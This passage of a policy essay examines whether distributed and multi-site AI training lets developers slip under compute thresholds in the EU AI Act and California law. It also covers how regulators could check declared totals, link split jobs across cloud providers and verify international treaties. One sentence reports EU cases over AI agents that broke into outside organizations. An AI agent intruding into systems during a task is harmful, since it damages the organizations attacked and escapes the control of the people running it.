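In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz extend this reply to the rest of the industry. They say that only around a dozen companies own data centers that can supply enough compute for a frontier model, even if they combine several sites. Governments therefore have few companies to watch. A newcomer would have to buy scarce chips, find sites and lay a lot of fiber, all of which is hard to do in secret.

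This is convincing for frontier models, but the thresholds are lower than the compute those models use. At 40% utilization, about 29,000 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, and 2,900 can perform 10^25. Many more than a dozen organizations can presumably buy or rent 2,900 chips. Some of the dozen are also cloud companies, and knowing who owns a data center doesn't reveal which customers are using it. Heim and Pilz answer that cloud companies already collect data on their customers' usage and could share it with the government, but this would require a reporting system that does not yet exist.

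Transformer adds that reinforcement learning could weaken the reply, because it needs less communication than pre-training and so might not require large sites or new fiber. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 is an early example. More than 800 scattered machines helped improve an existing model by generating answers for it to learn from. Generating the answers took four times as much compute as updating the model. If runs like this become a large part of frontier development, most of the compute could go to generating answers, which is the easiest part to scatter.

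The argument is much stronger for a hidden developer. Rahman's modeling study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), found that a developer could exceed every existing threshold on hardware that regulators would not require it to register, though at much higher cost. His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the cost "unappealing, but not prohibitive" in its *Summary* (2026). An ordinary company would have little reason to pay it to avoid publishing a safety report, but a government that wanted a secret model might, as might a developer facing an outright ban. The danger from evasion therefore depends partly on how strict the rules are, and current rules mostly require paperwork.

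### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball's alternative is to regulate the developer. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest a law for companies that spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plan to in the current one. The law would cover all of the company's risky activities, including how it guards its research secrets and screens its staff.

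Their reasons have little to do with where training takes place. They point out that OpenAI's o3-mini matched its larger predecessor o1 in mathematics and coding, although it probably took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Dozens of small models working together might also be as dangerous as a single large one. Counting will get harder too. Regulators would have to decide whether repeated work counts twice when a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, and when training ends if a model goes on learning after its release. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators could answer these questions, but that different states might answer them differently.

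A spending trigger has the advantage that a company's budget covers all its sites, so no one has to add up operations across them. California's law is already partly company-wide, since a single model above the threshold gives a company duties for its other models too.

But a spending trigger would mostly catch companies that regulators can already see. A developer that hides its computing from cloud companies would presumably hide its spending too. Internet-based projects could escape the trigger without hiding anything. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the most prominent startups in the field had raised a combined total of about $145 million, far below $1 billion a year. If one of their networks used more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model, a model threshold would still cover it, but the spending trigger would not.

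## The case that regulators can still verify the total

Even when a customer splits a training run among several cloud companies, each company has a record of its own part. The case for verification is that regulators can collect these records and add them up. Erben and colleagues divide the regulator's work into checking the totals that developers declare and finding training runs that nobody declared. Checking a declared total is much easier, because the regulator already knows whom to ask.

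### Checking a declared total

The easiest check is to calculate the total in several ways. The developer can make one estimate from its chips and another from the model's parameters and tokens, and the regulator can add a third based on electricity. The AI Act already requires developers to document how much energy a model consumed, or their best estimate. The regulator can divide that energy by the power each chip draws to get chip-hours, then put those into the hardware formula.

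In the earlier example of two training sites with 4,000 H100s each, the two formulas gave almost the same total. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the sites together should use about 16,100 megawatt-hours over the 60 days. A developer that reported this much electricity but only one site's chips would need to explain the discrepancy.

Honest estimates don't always agree this well. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two formulas can differ by up to a factor of 2. Erben and colleagues therefore treat a gap as evidence of non-compliance only when it exceeds a factor of 10. That threshold is very lenient for multi-site training. A developer that left out one of two equal sites would be off by a factor of 2, and one that left out eight of nine equal sites would still be within a factor of 10. Developers don't need to guess their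 own figures, so a regulator could reasonably question much smaller gaps.

A developer can also lie consistently. If it leaves out one site and halves the number of tokens it reports, both formulas give about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. Erben and colleagues admit that comparing a developer's own figures can't detect fraud. To detect it, the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware.

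The model's performance offers a rough outside check. A regulator could spot-check models that developers say are far below the threshold by using scaling laws to estimate their training compute from test scores. But better algorithms and distillation also raise scores, so a high score is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that the developer underreported.

### What several sites add

When a run uses several sites, the regulator needs the number and type of chips, the dates, the number format and the utilization for each site. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the Commission when they commit chips to a run, usually between a few days and two weeks before training starts. The notification would describe the clusters for each phase of training and possibly the network between distant sites. The regulator would then have a list of sites to compare with later records.

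Complete logs would be unwieldy, because in a cluster of 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every 30 minutes. Erben and colleagues would accept averages instead. Each average should cover only one site, since averaging across sites with different chips can give the wrong total. If the same chips use several number formats, the developer should use their peak speed in the smallest format. This may overstate the compute but shouldn't understate it.

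When different companies own the data centers, their records are harder to collect but more trustworthy. A company that rents out 4,000 H100s for 60 days has its own billing records, which don't depend on what the developer reports. At typical utilizations of 20% to 60%, those chips could perform between 4.1 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Two such rentals would total between 8.2 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP if the customer used all the rented time for one model. A regulator could tell from these records that there was a second site, but not whether the model passed 10^25 FLOP.

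### The Commission's powers and their use so far

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider for its technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, which should include records from every site. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A developer that hides a site therefore risks a fine for its answer as well as for failing to notify the Commission.

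The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026 and used them within weeks. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the first requests went to more than 30 providers. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties.

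Later reports are about AI agents that broke into outside organizations. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal cases against the two companies could open in December or January. The Commission does not appear to have challenged any developer's compute total yet, so nobody knows how well it can check one.

The Commission has limited means to verify the total. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, but according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, a law-firm note, it can interview people or carry out inspections only when it takes on the powers of a market surveillance authority. It would normally have to check a distant data center from documents.

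### Finding runs that nobody declared

To find an undeclared run, a regulator has to start from the hardware. Heim and colleagues proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that compute providers act as intermediaries, keeping records of large customers and helping governments check them. Providers already know how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how fast the connections between them are. A customer that rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for three months is probably training a large model.

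Know-your-customer rules would link those records to a named customer. Banks already have to identify their customers under anti-money-laundering laws. Erben and colleagues suggest that compute providers might record a large customer's corporate structure, real owners and purpose. The regulator could then check whether the customer had released a model in the EU without notifying the Commission.

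A regulator could also keep a map of large clusters and their owners. Some of this information is public. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. Governments could require owners to register large clusters and chip sellers to report large sales, and could use satellite images and data on electricity use to look for unregistered sites. Erben and colleagues would keep the more intrusive monitoring as a last resort for companies suspected of persistent fraud.

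A map shows which developers could have trained a large model, but not which ones did. A developer with five medium-sized sites might use them for five separate projects or for one model, and the map would look the same. To tell the difference, the regulator needs to know which jobs helped train the same model.

### Linking jobs across cloud companies

Ball objected that customers can stay anonymous by keeping each part of a run below the limit. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) respond with a method for linking the parts. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, and that these companies can identify their customers and measure each job without looking at its code or data. The companies would also have to report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using a customer identifier in place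 of a name, but such shared reporting barely exists yet.

Last, Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. Most runs take around 100 days, and a model that took much longer would be out of date on release. They therefore count it as a success if a developer training in secret has to stretch the run to three years or more, even if the run is still possible.

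The method first sorts jobs by total operations, operations per second and the bandwidth between machines. A job that exceeds the limits on all three counts as training, and a job that exceeds one or two counts as possible training. For a model threshold of 10^26 operations, the suggested limit on total operations is 10^24 per job, because small jobs may add up to a large one.

The next step gathers all of one customer's suspicious jobs, whichever companies ran them. It adds up jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a certain amount of data. An inspector looks closer if the sum passes the model threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within three to four years.

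In the earlier example of a run split among four providers, each part used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the know-your-customer limit but 30 times this method's limit for a single job. The parts also exchange data because they are training the same model, so the central body would add them up and find that the customer had passed 10^26 FLOP.

Seferis and Fist also argue that a developer who disguises training as other work can add activity to the job but can't remove the computing that training needs, so the job would still exceed the limits.

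They acknowledge that the method fails if the parts of a run can train almost independently and exchange next to no data. Such a run would be even harder to detect if each part could also be small. They think low-communication training is still far from this point. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes in 16-bit numbers, so 200 exchanges would move about 400 terabytes from each site, though compression would reduce this. But the experiments they cite used models with at most a billion parameters, and the methods have since worked on a much larger one, Covenant-72B.

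The method also depends heavily on identifying customers correctly. If someone rents from each provider through a different company, the central body can link the jobs only if the providers have identified the real owner of those companies. Seferis and Fist don't list this as a way the method could fail, because they assume identification works.

The EU's lower threshold would be harder to police. A limit of one hundredth of it would be 10^23 FLOP, which about 29 H100s can perform in 100 days at 40% utilization. Far more than ten companies can rent out 29 chips, and many ordinary customers use that many. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms in order to miss fewer runs, but they had frontier developers in mind, and there are few of those.

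Their paper's analysis rests on assumptions. They did not test the method on providers' records, and they note that the public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training, so it is unclear how many innocent customers the method would flag. The paper does show that splitting a run among providers does not prevent detection if the providers share information.

### Company-owned sites, foreign sites and trade secrets

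A developer that owns its data centers has no independent provider to report on it. Erben and colleagues concede that provider records are less useful when the developer and the cloud company are closely integrated or the same company. This gap is large because Google is both a developer and a cloud company. Chipmakers still have records of what they sold, and utilities have records of how much power a site used. These records can show that a company has more capacity than it admits, but not which model it trained. To find that out, the regulator depends on the developer's own records or staff.

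Another difficulty is that about 75% of data centers are outside Europe. This matters less for a declared model. If a company offers a model in the EU, the Commission can ask it for records from a site in Texas and fine it for false ones. But the Commission can't easily make an American cloud company confirm those records. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary arrangement in which developers ask their cloud companies for usage data as proof of compliance. Honest developers would have little reason to refuse, but the arrangement wouldn't stop a developer from leaving out a provider. Finding undeclared runs abroad would require cooperation with other governments, especially the United States.

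Companies also worry that monitoring would expose trade secrets. The number of chips and their utilization are less sensitive than a model's design or the size of its dataset, which is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware formula. Seferis and Fist's method doesn't need the customer's code or data either. But a central body that links jobs across providers would know who is training a large model and roughly when they will finish. Competitors and foreign governments would want that information, so the body would need very good security.

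### Stricter proposals

Some researchers want verification that would work even against a government determined to cheat. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

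At 40% utilization, 16 H100s need about 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and five years to perform 10^24. A hundred such groups together could perform 10^24 in 18 days, ignoring losses from slow communication. Limiting cluster size is therefore not enough by itself, as Rahman's finding about unregistered hardware also suggests. Scher and colleagues propose that governments locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and give inspectors continuing physical access. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, because otherwise the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of three each year and the limits would have to fall with it. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

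In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look for methods that could verify many different rules. They describe six layers of verification, three that use technology and three that rely on people. Each layer should be able to expose a violation on its own, so a cheater would have to get past all six. The table lists these layers along with the chip registry and the limit on cluster size.

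| Measure | Use when a run has several sites | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programs | Staff at any site or cloud company can report the run | The EU has a reporting tool; rewards are a further step |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors can compare accounts from different sites | Legal powers, but no new technology |
| National intelligence | Agencies can look for hidden sites | Available now, but other countries can't easily check the findings |
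| Chip registry with location checks | Governments can see where a company's chips are | New laws, and a treaty for worldwide coverage |
| Limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities | Inspectors can check every larger site | A treaty |
| Power sensors and partial re-runs of training | Inspectors can compare each site's claimed work with its power use | New devices, secure computers for the analysis and more research |
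| Network taps | Inspectors can check the data that chips exchange | New devices and more research |
| Security features in chips | Chips at every site log their own work | More secure designs, and perhaps replacement of existing chips |

Whistleblowing is the most practical of these for now. The AI Office has a reporting tool for whistleblowers, and EU law protects people who report violations of the AI Act from retaliation. Baker and colleagues would add incentives for coming forward, possibly including rewards. A run across several sites needs more people, and if it uses rented chips, some of them work for other companies. But a technician at one site may not know that the work is part of a larger run. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs ready to use but can't say how effective they would be, because that depends on how many people know and how loyal they are.

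The technical layers could give much stronger evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around them until research and infrastructure advance substantially. A chip registry has a similar weakness. Scher and colleagues warn that owners could evade remote checks, for example by not updating a chip's software, so inspectors would need to know where the chips are and be able to visit them.

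Baker and colleagues account for multi-site training by treating thousands of chips as one cluster, even when the chips are in many places, as long as a single organization controls them. Their definition excludes a training run over the internet on chips with many independent owners, however large the run.
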